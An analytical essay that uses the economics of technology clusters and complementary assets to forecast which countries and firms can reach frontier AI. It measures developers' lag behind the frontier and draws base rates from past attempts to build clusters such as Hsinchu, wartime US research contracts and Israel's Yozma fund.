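# Which new countries and firms can reach frontier AI: a forecast from the economics of technology clusters

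## Background: technology clusters, complementary assets and frontier AI

A technology cluster is a region, such as Silicon Valley, where many firms, workers and suppliers in a frontier technology sit close together. Since the late nineteenth century, economists have tried to explain why an industry that could in principle operate almost anywhere gathers in a few places and stays there. A separate line of research, dating from the 1980s, is about who profits when an invention succeeds, which is often somebody other than the inventor. Governments and investors now ask which new countries and firms will build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and both lines of research bear on that question.

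### How a frontier model is made

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. They fix the strength of the connections in a neural network, a program of layered processing units that loosely resemble neurons. A training algorithm sets the weights by running examples through the network and adjusting the connections whenever the output is wrong (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Most leading models share one network design, the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most to each other. Building a model requires data, specialised labour and computing power.

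Training runs in stages, and each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer begins with random weights and trains the network on enormous quantities of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the result a base model, which is generally not yet suited to practical use.

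*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how a developer built a family of open language models, some of which trained on about 22 trillion tokens. Pretraining took most of the computing power, so the developer settled the main choices beforehand in small experiments. The team fitted a rule for the learning rate (how far the algorithm moves the weights at each adjustment) across models of several sizes. It chose the mixture of training text by predicting how each mixture would score at full size, since scores from small trials can mislead. Pretraining therefore requires many chips and a lot of text, but also people who can judge which small experiments predict the results of a large run.

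Further training makes the base model useful. The *K2-Horizon* models first went through several rounds of "mid-training", which increased the amount of text they could handle at once and introduced examples of multi-step tasks. In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model on good sample answers, adjust it towards answers that people prefer, and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. These steps require higher-quality data, human judges, well-designed practice tasks and a lot of computing power.

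That last demand appears to be growing. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from model size alone. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tests how best to split a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to about 28% as budgets grew. The models were tiny by commercial standards, so the percentages probably do not carry over. If the direction does, post-training will not let an entrant short of chips reach the frontier with little computing power.

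The developer then has to serve the model to users, a step called inference. Every answer takes computing power, and "reasoning" models take more because they write out intermediate steps first. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) notes that serving a large model often takes more computing power than training it did. Serving also needs data centres that stay up under load and software that spreads the work across them. It brings in revenue, and users' corrections can become training data for the next model. An entrant that can train a strong model but cannot serve it widely may struggle to pay for a successor.

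All of these stages require capital, because a developer pays for chips and salaries long before it earns revenue from customers. Some developers own their computing power, while others rent it, often from a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that own very large cloud data centres.

### Why firms in the same trade gather in one place

Alfred Marshall gave the classic account of clustering in *Principles of Economics* (1890). Coal, clay or the patronage of a royal court might first bring a trade to a town. Marshall argued that the trade then stayed because of shared workers, shared suppliers and the spread of ideas. *Tech Clusters* (Kerr and Robert-Nicoud, 2020) matches each of these reasons to an example from Silicon Valley, drawing heavily on AnnaLee Saxenian's study of the region.

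A town full of employers in one trade offers workers what Marshall called "a constant market for skill". The owner of an isolated factory who loses a specialist may be unable to find another, and the specialist has no other employer nearby. In a cluster, the owner can quickly hire another specialist and the specialist can quickly find another job. One Silicon Valley engineer described quitting on a Friday and starting elsewhere on the Monday, with no need to sell the house or move the children to another school. That security makes it safer to spend years learning a narrow skill, which gives every employer more specialists to hire.

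Suppliers also gather around the main industry, because a supplier that works for many neighbouring firms can keep an expensive, highly specialised machine busy, which a small firm cannot do alone. An early Apple executive wanted the company's vendors "next door". Flextronics, a contract manufacturer, worked alongside its customers' design engineers at the start of each project, even when mass production would later go abroad.

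Ideas also spread in such a town. Marshall wrote that the mysteries of the trade are "as it were in the air", as neighbours discuss a new method, adopt it and add their own improvements. A well-known symbol of this in Silicon Valley is the Wagon Wheel, a bar in Mountain View where semiconductor engineers went after work to drink, gossip and boast about technical troubles. Much of what people pass on in this way is tacit knowledge, which they learn by working together and which documents do not fully convey. Kerr and Robert-Nicoud review research that finds the spread of ideas to be the most local of Marshall's three forces. Firms learn directly from their closest neighbours and only indirectly from firms across the region.

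Economists call the resulting productivity gains agglomeration economies. They have a price, which Duranton and Kerr (2015), in *The Logic of Agglomeration*, put into a simple model. Let *N* be the population of a place. Firms there can pay a wage *w(N)*, which rises with *N* because of Marshall's forces. Living and working there costs *H(N)*, which also rises, through rents and congestion. A resident's net benefit is

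*w(N) − H(N)*,

and it climbs at first, peaks, and then declines. People usually go on arriving past the peak, so a successful cluster ends up larger and dearer than would suit its members best. For anyone hoping to start a cluster, the other end of the curve matters more. Where *N* is small the net benefit is small, and each newcomer improves the place mainly for those who come later. Nobody gains much by going first.

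Marshall saw that railways and the telegraph had two opposing effects on where industry is located. Cheaper transport lets every place buy from far away, which concentrates production. But anything that makes people readier to move spreads skill, as when English mechanics taught other countries to use English machinery and then to build it. Both effects are strong in AI. A developer can sell a model's answers across the world with almost no transport cost, which favours a few centres of production, but the people who know how to make the model can emigrate.

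### Who profits from an invention

Marshall's forces explain where know-how collects but not who controls its use. David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper, sets out to explain why firms that pioneer a technology so often see others profit from it. His explanation rests largely on two conditions.

One condition is appropriability, meaning how well the innovator can stop others from copying. Patents help in a few industries, such as chemicals, and less elsewhere. Secrecy helps if the product does not reveal the method, and tacit knowledge helps because rivals cannot learn it just by reading. The second condition is access to complementary assets, the other things an innovator must own or rent to turn an idea into a working product. The British firm EMI pioneered the CAT scanner, but hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI was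 poorly placed to provide. General Electric already had those capabilities, built a competing machine and overtook EMI.

If a method is easy to copy, many firms will have it, and competition will drive down what any of them can charge for the method alone. If everyone who uses the method also needs an asset that few people own and nobody can quickly add to, the users will bid against each other for it, and its price will rise until its owners capture much of the gain. Teece calls an asset in fixed supply a bottleneck. He thought that if established firms held a complete monopoly over it, all of the profits could go to them.

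Whether the innovator should rent or own a complementary asset depends on how many suppliers offer it. If many do, a contract is enough, because the innovator can switch suppliers. If only a few do, renting is risky, because the supplier may refuse to invest in an unproven product, or may learn the technology and become a competitor. In that case, Teece advised owning the critical asset, or at least a minority stake in it, provided that the innovator has the cash and its imitators cannot build the same asset sooner.

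Azoulay and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI. Google researchers described the transformer in a freely available paper in 2017, universities teach the underlying science, and patents protect little of it, but data centres are much harder to obtain than this knowledge. The complementary assets that Azoulay and colleagues list are the computing environment, the capacity to serve models, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data and user feedback. They predicted a concentrated industry in which newcomers mostly build applications on top of other firms' models. They also noted that this prediction could fail if cheaper training methods made the largest data centres matter less.

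AI methods are only partly public, though. Developers can keep a model's weights secret, and Azoulay and colleagues stress that training involves a craft of trial and error that textbooks seldom cover. They compare it to recombinant DNA, where the science was open but the technique spread for years mainly through long apprenticeships with the pioneers. Entrants can read the published methods, but they need experienced people for the craft, so talent belongs among the complementary assets they must secure, together with chips, cloud and data centres, and capital.

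*Going Headless?* (2026), an analysis of firms that build AI products for a single industry, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same theory. It classes computing power as a generic asset, one that needs no tailoring to a particular innovation, and argues that it gives firms little advantage because anyone can rent it. That seems right for those firms, but for a frontier developer it depends on whether anyone can rent enough. The chips are fairly generic, since the same processor can train any company's model. But Teece did not worry about generic assets because firms can easily add more when they run short, and that is doubtful for the most advanced chips and the largest data centres. He added that an owner can rarely lock up an asset completely without a government's cooperation, which governments often give. A government that bars the sale of advanced chips to a country makes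 a generic asset a bottleneck for that country alone.

Peterson (2026) points out in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* that some suppliers of computing services to two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also invest in them, and so may gain from those sales as well as from their shares.

Teece's theory explains how profits are divided from an invention that already works, so it needs one adjustment before it can be used to forecast entry. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, acknowledged that the original paper dealt with a single, commercially viable innovation and did not address why so many inventions never become viable. A country or firm can build a frontier model without profiting from it. A state may accept losses that would ruin a company, so high chip prices can stop a company while a state continues, whereas a refusal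 to sell chips can stop both.

### A new firm and a new cluster

A spinoff is a firm founded by people who left an established firm in the same industry. If several senior researchers leave an established AI company and start their own a few streets away, the new firm has Marshall's advantages from its first day, because it is inside an existing technology cluster. It can hire from its neighbours, use their suppliers and learn what they are trying. It still has to find chips and money. If it succeeds, it becomes another frontier developer in the same region and under the same government as the others.

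A country with no such cluster that sets out to create one has to bring together researchers, employers and suppliers, each of whom has good reason to wait for the others. In Duranton and Kerr's model, the country starts where *N* is small and the net benefit is low. *"Old Economy" Inputs for "New Economy" Outcomes*, a study of regions in several countries, also found that what starts a cluster can differ greatly from what keeps it going. If the country succeeded, it would add a new place, and a new government, to those with frontier AI.

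People often confuse these two events, partly because some cases fall between them. A country may have one strong developer and little around it. That developer is in the position of Marshall's isolated factory. It may build an excellent model and then be unable to replace the people who leave. A foreign company may also open a laboratory inside an existing cluster to hire skilled people there, without creating a cluster at home.

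The obstacles therefore differ between entrants. A spinoff full of experienced researchers gains little by hiring more of them if it cannot get chips, and a rich state with finished data centres gains little from another building if nobody there has managed a large training run. Economists would call the missing input in each case the binding input, meaning the one whose shortage currently holds the entrant back, so that more of any other would help little. Money can relieve some shortages, such as a lack of chips that are freely on sale. Others depend on policy, such as an export licence or a visa, and a shortage of tacit knowledge may require hiring or years of practice. Forecasting who will reach frontier AI means identifying each likely entrant's binding input and judging whether money, policy or time can relieve the shortage before the frontier has moved on.

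## Deciding what counts as reaching the frontier, and measuring who is there

The number of newcomers a forecaster expects at the frontier depends heavily on how the frontier is defined. If it means holding the best score at a given moment, very few developers qualify, and a newcomer's odds are poor. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, calls the lead largely a contest among the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If it means training a competitive model of one's own, a newcomer's odds are fairly good, and dozens of Chinese companies already qualify, including the food-delivery firm Meituan.

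A forecaster also has to choose between a fixed bar and a moving one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest score of any public model on one broad index when it came out in August 2025, and two Chinese companies passed that score in April 2026. Almost any developer that keeps improving will eventually clear a fixed bar. A moving bar is harder, because the entrant has to improve at least as fast as the leaders. A fixed bar suits a government worried about one particular dangerous ability, but a moving bar is more useful for finding the input that holds an entrant back, since an entrant can double its stock of chips and still fall further behind the leaders.

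A developer's distance from the moving frontier is its lag, the number of months between the release of the best public model and the release of the developer's model that matches it on the same measure. A developer is at the frontier if its lag is about three months or less, a close follower if its lag is about three to twelve months, and distant if it trains its own models with a lag of more than a year.

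These cut-offs are conventions, but the pace of model releases helps in interpreting them. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since 2025. At that pace, three months covers nearly two releases and a year covers about seven.

### Computing a lag

Most measures start from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark covers everything, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. An entrant's lag is the time between the release of its new model and the release of the earliest public model that scored at least as high.

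Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 151.60. GPT-5, from 7 August 2025, falls just short at 150.00. The first model to reach the mark appears to be Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.45. So

*lag = 20 April 2026 − 18 November 2025 = 153 days*,

or about five months, which made Moonshot a close follower that spring.

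This lag is uncertain because Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.44 to 159.28. At the low end, GPT-5 would already have matched it, and the lag would be 256 days. At the high end, Kimi K2.6 would have beaten every public model available at the time, and the lag would be zero.

The frontier also rises in steps, so a small difference in score can change a model's lag by months. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max came out in preview on the same day as Kimi K2.6 and scored 150.16, which gives it the same lag of five months. If it had scored 0.2 points lower, its lag would have been over eight months.

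The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached paying users on 23 October 2026, with the weights to follow by 4 November (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts from the day the weights became public. He finds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis 64 days earlier, which puts its release on 1 September. Counting from 23 October instead gives a lag of 52 days.

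Raschka also gives a third figure, 93 days, the age of that level of capability on 3 December. It grows by a day every day until Moonshot releases something better. The lag at release is a better measure of what a developer can do, while the later figure better reflects what its users have. The gap between the two widens when releases slow down. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Z.ai, another Beijing developer, has already missed its November date for a flagship model, GLM-5.5.

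### Why the published gaps disagree

Most published comparisons measure how far the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models, which people can use only through a service. This gap roughly indicates how far China trails the United States, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but Amazon also publishes weights and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

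In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points, according to its *open weights vs closed weights models*. Raschka's figures for individual flagship models are mostly in the same range. He finds a lag of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December.

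A comparison of 17 benchmarks in 2026 produced longer lags. The analysts set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. They dropped a data point when the benchmark had left out a model that would probably have changed the result. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks, whose questions are not publicly available, and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones.

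The most likely reason for the difference is that developers have access to the public questions but not the private ones. Public questions and answers are on the internet, so they can leak into the training text, and a model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Even without a leak, developers can tune a model to a public test by building practice tasks that closely resemble it. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they selected, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, which they attributed partly to the better software around it.

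Some of the gap on private tests may be an artefact of how the models are tested. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. OpenAI has had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised closed models' scores. Still, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports lags longer than four months on narrower tests, with about seven months on reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months on cyber capabilities. A broad public index probably understates how far the followers lag.

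Studies also disagree on whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. In the second era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, it took 8.5 months. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but the 17-benchmark comparison found that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

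Neither trend is supported well enough to project far into the future. The evidence for the halving is one or two catch-up events in each of three eras, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the boundaries of those eras. The evidence for the widening is somewhat better because the trend appears separately in the public and private tests, but it predates Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

All of these figures leave out models that developers have trained but not released. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and they estimate a delay of about 114 days for Claude Fable 5. If a leader waits 114 days and a follower releases as soon as training ends, a public lag of 64 days means the actual lag is 178 days, or nearly six months. They also point out that such delays are not new, so the delays probably affect the size of the lag more than its trend.

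Other published figures for the gap measure different things. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, relays a report in The Information that traces this conditional forecast to internal discussions at the Chinese developer DeepSeek in October. Researchers there put the gap at about three to six months and thought it could reach nine if American companies stopped distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was more pessimistic in July, putting China six to 18 months behind, as Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*.

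ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap in June 2026. The estimate is a difference in scores, which do not convert into months at a steady rate. Epoch AI compares its 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, but the average lag it measured was only four months.

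Much of this disagreement does not affect how developers are sorted into levels. Most Chinese developers with a measured lag are close followers whether the best Chinese models are four months behind or nine. Moonshot is the exception, because its newest model is at the frontier on the public figures but would drop to close follower if the private tests are more reliable.

### Measures that mislead

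A model's parameter count is a poor measure of how far it lags the frontier. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November 2026 with 750 billion parameters, and the company says that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. Training computation is not a much better measure. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 1% of the computation that xAI used for Grok 4, though its figure for Grok 4 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher. Because computing power is an input, a forecast that also uses it to define the outcome will make chips appear to be the only thing that determines who reaches the frontier.

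Counting launches or users creates a different error. Gul reports that Xiaomi, a maker of consumer electronics, released its first MiMo models in 2025 and within a year had nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 was in the top three there within weeks. People choose models partly on price, so heavy traffic is weak evidence of how close a company is to the frontier, though it is good evidence that the company can attract users.

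A single leaderboard can also mislead, because its ranking depends on which tests it includes. Artificial Analysis ranks the same two models differently on two of its own indexes. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives that model 55 points on the Intelligence Index, which combines ten evaluations. Willison noted that this put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all on 53. Raschka used the firm's Progress Index, which he prefers for comparisons over time, and there Fable 5.1 had already reached Kimi's level. Before moving a developer from one level to another, a forecaster should want at least two indexes to agree, and preferably a private test as well.

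Even an accurate estimate of a developer's lag does not show how it would fare alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capabilities that Chinese companies build with their own chips, people and data from those they derive from the United States, for example through distillation or smuggled chips. They would rather know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. We cannot infer that from the lag, because a follower that depends on the leader would slow down too.

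### Who is there in late 2026

Each developer's lag below is measured at the release of the model named. Lags based on Epoch AI's index are calculated by applying the subtraction above to its published scores. Older measurements are a less reliable guide to December 2026.

| Developer | Home city | Founded | Approximate lag in months | Model and date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco | 2021 | 0 | Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 (Raschka) |
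| OpenAI | San Francisco | 2015 | under 2 | GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 (Willison) |
| Google | Mountain View | 1998 | under 2 | Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 (Willison) |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing | 2023 | 2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October–November 2026 (Raschka) |
| Meta | Menlo Park | 2004 | 2 | Muse Spark, April 2026 (Epoch AI) |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | 1999 | 5 | Qwen 3.6 Max, April 2026 (Epoch AI) |
| Amazon | Seattle | 1994 | 6 | Ergo, December 2026 (Raschka) |
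| Z.ai | Beijing | 2019 | 6–8 | GLM-5.1, April 2026; GLM-5.3 on cyber tests, October 2026 (Epoch AI) |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | 2023 | 7–8 | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 (Epoch AI) |

On these figures, the first four developers are at the frontier, though Moonshot's place is the least secure. Meta may well be a close follower by now, because its two-month lag dates from April and Gul leaves it out of the leading three. The remaining four are close followers. xAI, which started in 2023, is missing because its last clear reading is too old. That reading is from July 2025, when Grok 4 narrowly topped Epoch AI's index. Several other Chinese companies, such as ByteDance and Tencent, may also be close followers, but they have no dated lag of this kind.

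Three of the nine companies were founded after 2020: Moonshot, DeepSeek and Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. Adding xAI would make it four of ten. Founding years understate how open the field has been, because long-established companies such as Amazon and Alibaba only later began to train models that could compete with the leaders.

All nine are based in the United States or China. Google comes closest to an exception, because its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, began as a London company and still has its head office there. The French company Mistral came near the front of the open-weight field in December 2023 with its Mixtral model, but Cloutier and colleagues mention only American and Chinese models in their history of the field since then.

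The nine companies are also clustered within their two countries, with four in the San Francisco Bay Area, two in Beijing, two in Hangzhou and one in Seattle. Since 2020, new firms have fairly often reached the frontier or come close to it, always in places that already had an established AI or internet company. No new country has done so.

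## Taking base rates from past attempts to build technology clusters

Frontier AI has existed for only a few years, so the absence of new countries since 2020 is weak evidence about the next ten years. Forecasters have a longer record in technology clusters, which governments, universities and business groups have tried to build since the 1950s in fields from electronics to clean energy. The share of similar past attempts that succeeded, called the base rate, gives forecasters a starting estimate for any country before they consider that country's researchers, chips or money.

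### How new clusters started in the 1990s

Much advice on building a technology cluster is based on Silicon Valley as it is now, but some of the region's features may be results of its success. Governments that want their own Silicon Valley try to supply a great university and plenty of venture capital, which is money invested in young, risky companies in exchange for shares, because the region has both. But venture capitalists tend to settle where there are already companies to invest in.

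Timothy Bresnahan, Alfonso Gambardella and AnnaLee Saxenian got around this problem in *"Old Economy" Inputs for "New Economy" Outcomes* by studying clusters close to their start. Their two-year project covered Ireland, India, Israel, Taiwan, Scandinavia, Northern Virginia and Cambridge, England, mostly during the 1990s. They compared these places with the Silicon Valley of the 1960s, which they reconstructed with help from Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel.

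In *Building High-Tech Clusters*, Bresnahan and Gambardella (2004) defined a cluster as a concentration of firms in one place and one sector, and judged its success by whether the cluster as a whole grew. Most of the regions they chose had double-digit annual growth in new firms, revenue, jobs and exports from information technology. In Israel, the sector made up as much as a third of exports. Cambridge came close to success, producing many start-ups, but never matched the growth of the others.

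The main finding is that agglomeration economies do little to start a cluster, but they arise almost naturally once it has taken off and keep it going. Before that, the regions relied on ordinary business advantages: a large supply of skilled workers, managers who could build a company, and links to customers. Duranton and Kerr's model likewise implies that the first companies need a reason to locate there other than being near other companies.

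Skilled workers were one such reason. All of the regions began with less high-tech employment than the education of their workforce would suggest, so an employer could probably hire good engineers without outbidding many rivals. The customers were mostly elsewhere, and many were American technology companies. SSTI, an American organisation that supports technology-based economic development, stresses in its summary of the study that the new firms avoided competing with established products. They made products that worked alongside the established ones, and some of these might later become competitors. Firms could also grow by serving customers outside the United States, as Scandinavian firms did in wireless telephony while the United States took a different approach to the technology.

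The growth of a few companies mattered at least as much as the number of start-ups. Timing also mattered. Each cluster formed when a new technology was opening up markets, as the integrated circuit did in the 1960s and the internet did in the 1990s.

These findings are encouraging for a country that wants an AI industry, but less so for one that wants a frontier developer. Companies that build applications on American models or supply equipment for data centres are following the route that worked in the 1990s, but a company that trains a frontier model competes with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from the start, the kind of contest the successful regions avoided.

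### Hsinchu

Taiwan's Hsinchu Science-Based Industrial Park, which opened in 1980, is probably the clearest case of a government deliberately helping to build a technology cluster. According to Luger, in *Science and Technology Parks at the Millennium*, the government used the park to draw people away from the island's dominant cities and coordinated it with investment in infrastructure, higher education, research and housing. The developers made the park look like Silicon Valley to attract Taiwanese engineers working in California.

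By 1999 Hsinchu had 272 firms and 72,623 jobs. The seven other parks Luger lists for comparison, in Singapore, France, the United States, Japan, Ireland, India and Britain, had about 32,000 jobs in total. Hsinchu's number of firms was less unusual, since Singapore's park had 226 and the one in Rennes had 250. But its firms employed about 267 people on average, compared with 26 to 57 in the other parks. Part of the difference is probably that Hsinchu made computers and chips, and factories employ more people than laboratories do. The difference is still consistent with the finding that a cluster depends on companies that grow.

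The returning engineers matter most for a forecast because they had learned the trade inside the leading cluster and could bring home its tacit knowledge and contacts among American customers. Hsinchu's best-known company, TSMC, started in 1987 and manufactures chips that other companies design, so it complemented the American chip industry more than it competed with it.

Bresnahan and his colleagues concluded that governments do badly when they try to create a cluster by directing it, but can help by investing in education and infrastructure. Hsinchu doesn't fit the first claim well, because the state planned the park, but it does fit the second, because most of what the state paid for was useful to any firm that came. It is hard to tell how much the park itself added, because Taiwan's whole economy was growing at the time.

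### What wartime research contracts did for American regions

A single case cannot settle whether public money can start a cluster. *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) uses a far larger sample, which includes every contract signed by the US Office of Scientific Research and Development. Between 1940 and 1945, this wartime agency paid firms and universities to work on radar, early computing, penicillin and many other technologies. Its more than 2,200 contracts were worth over $9 billion in today's money, or roughly $4 million each. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents. Before the war, it had funded very little research outside agriculture.

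Gross and Sampat treat each combination of a county and a technology as a separate cluster, so electronics and chemistry in the same county are two clusters. They measure how strongly the war affected each cluster by the share of its 1940s patents that came from the agency's contracts, then compare patenting before and after the war in the more and less affected clusters. The two groups had followed parallel trends before 1940, which makes it less likely that the agency simply chose places that were already pulling ahead.

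After the war, patenting in the two groups diverged, and by 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than unfunded ones. Doubling the agency's share of a cluster's patents was associated with 20% more patenting by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, when the data end. Firm creation and employment in related industries also grew faster in the counties where the research took place.

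The agency closed after the war, but its effect kept growing. Gross and Sampat show that neither inventions building directly on the wartime work nor later patents by the firms and inventors who had taken part explain the growth. Continued federal funding helped some places, but the growth did not depend on it. The remaining explanation is agglomeration, as firms moved in, new ones started, and patenting in each cluster became less concentrated in a few organisations. Marshall's forces would produce this pattern, but the evidence for them comes partly from ruling out other explanations. The war may also have changed these counties in other ways that are hard to separate from the contracts.

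Clusters can take years to grow, so an early judgement of a programme may be wrong. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patenting rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell back almost to its old level. By 1960 it was ten times its pre-war level, but an evaluator in the late 1940s might well have called the effort a failure.

The results are stronger evidence for public research spending than for the possibility of building a cluster from nothing. The agency gave its contracts to firms and universities that could already do the work, and the spending widened the gaps between American regions. If AI follows the same pattern, large public research budgets will most help places that already have capable laboratories.

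### Programmes that disappointed

Governments have more often funded science parks, groups of laboratories and offices meant to attract technology companies. Luger and Goldstein surveyed all 116 research parks operating in the United States around 1990, more than half of which had opened during the 1980s. Drawing on that work, Luger reports that one in four parks started between 1954 and 1990 failed altogether as property developments, and that half of the survivors had to change their focus to stay viable. About three in eight therefore survived with their original plan. Even those were not necessarily successful clusters, because a park can fill its offices without changing the region around it.

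*The Role of Government in Regional Technology Development* (Wallsten, 2001) directly tested how science parks and federal funding for small technology firms affected American counties. It used instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to separate a policy's effect from the reasons a place adopted it. Science parks had no effect on high-tech employment or private venture capital. The Small Business Innovation Research programme, which funds small technology firms, had no apparent effect on high-tech employment and may have displaced private investment. Science parks and similar projects could be large. When Wallsten wrote, Hong Kong was spending more than $2 billion on one park, and Malaysia had just opened Cyberjaya, a planned high-tech region of 7,100 acres.

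SSTI objected strongly to his study of parks, arguing that comparing employment five years before and after a park opened was too short a test, and that a park of a few buildings could hardly show up in the figures for a large county. SSTI has an interest in such programmes, but the experience of Middlesex County suggests that it is right about the time needed. *Do High Technology Policies Work?* examined seven policies in American metropolitan areas between 1988 and 1998 and found that research parks and programmes of grants and loans raised high-tech employment, even after allowing for location and agglomeration. The two studies conflict on both parks and subsidies. Both probably have a modest effect that depends heavily on where they are.

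*Government Incentives for Entrepreneurship* (Lerner, 2022) supports that reading. Firms in high-tech regions that won awards from the small-business programme doubled in size over the next ten years, adding 47 employees on average, while winners elsewhere added 13. Awards outperformed the alternative only where private venture investors were already active, yet politicians spread the money so widely that in almost every recent year each of the 435 congressional districts received at least one award.

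Lerner's most detailed example of failure is the American clean-energy programme. The Department of Energy set it up in 2005 but had no money for it until the stimulus act of 2009. It then spent more than $34 billion in under four years on loan guarantees and grants for risky projects, almost $2 billion more than venture capitalists put into the field. Many private investors held back until they could see which companies the government would choose. The criteria were unclear and the individual awards were huge, so companies hired lobbyists, including more than half of the clean-technology companies backed by New Enterprise Associates, a large venture firm. Several of the funded companies went bankrupt, including the solar manufacturer Solyndra and the battery maker A123 Systems. Clean technology fell from 14.9% of American venture investment in 2009 to 1.5% in the first nine months of 2019.

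The government does not deserve all of the blame, because independent venture investments in clean energy also lost money over the period. The programme spent nearly four times as much as the wartime research agency, so a shortage of money cannot explain the difference in their results. A better explanation may be that the wartime agency paid for things the military needed and would use, such as radar, whereas the clean-energy companies had to find their own customers after the government chose them.

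Saudi Arabia had a similar experience with venture capital. Its government spent tens of billions of dollars promoting the industry, including a $45 billion commitment to SoftBank's Vision Fund, a global technology fund, but Saudi firms raised only $50 million of venture capital in 2018 and $67 million in 2019. The 2018 figure was 0.006% of the country's output, one-sixtieth of the share in Israel. Lerner's account of China has held up less well. Chinese government-sponsored venture funds attracted over $231 billion in 2015, more than five times what all other investors worldwide committed to venture funds that year, and fundraising then fell by nearly 90% between late 2016 and late 2018. He took this as a sign of waste, but Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, all in cities with many technology companies, later reached the frontier or came close. It is unclear how much the state funds contributed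 to these firms, but the collapse in fundraising did not prevent their later success.

A lack of venture capital seems to explain only a small part of why regions differ. *Venture Capital, Entrepreneurship, and Economic Growth* (2011) estimates that venture capital funds fewer than 4% of new firms, even in Silicon Valley. Without any venture capital, the gap between the top and bottom tenths of American regions would shrink by at most 13%. Frontier AI firms need far more capital than ordinary start-ups, so money may matter more for them.

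Public money can work when capital is what a region lacks. Israel had capable engineers in the 1980s, but the Jerusalem Institute of Management concluded in 1987 that 60% of the entrepreneurs in earlier public programmes had met their technical goals and then failed because they could not sell their products or raise more money. In 1992 the government set up Yozma, a $100 million fund that typically put in $8 million of every $20 million that a new venture fund raised. It aimed to attract foreign investors who knew how to build companies and find customers abroad. Each fund could buy out the government's share cheaply if its investments did well. Ten funds joined, and a decade later they were managing $2.9 billion. Yozma supplied what Israel lacked, but the same fund would probably have achieved little in a country without Israel's engineers.

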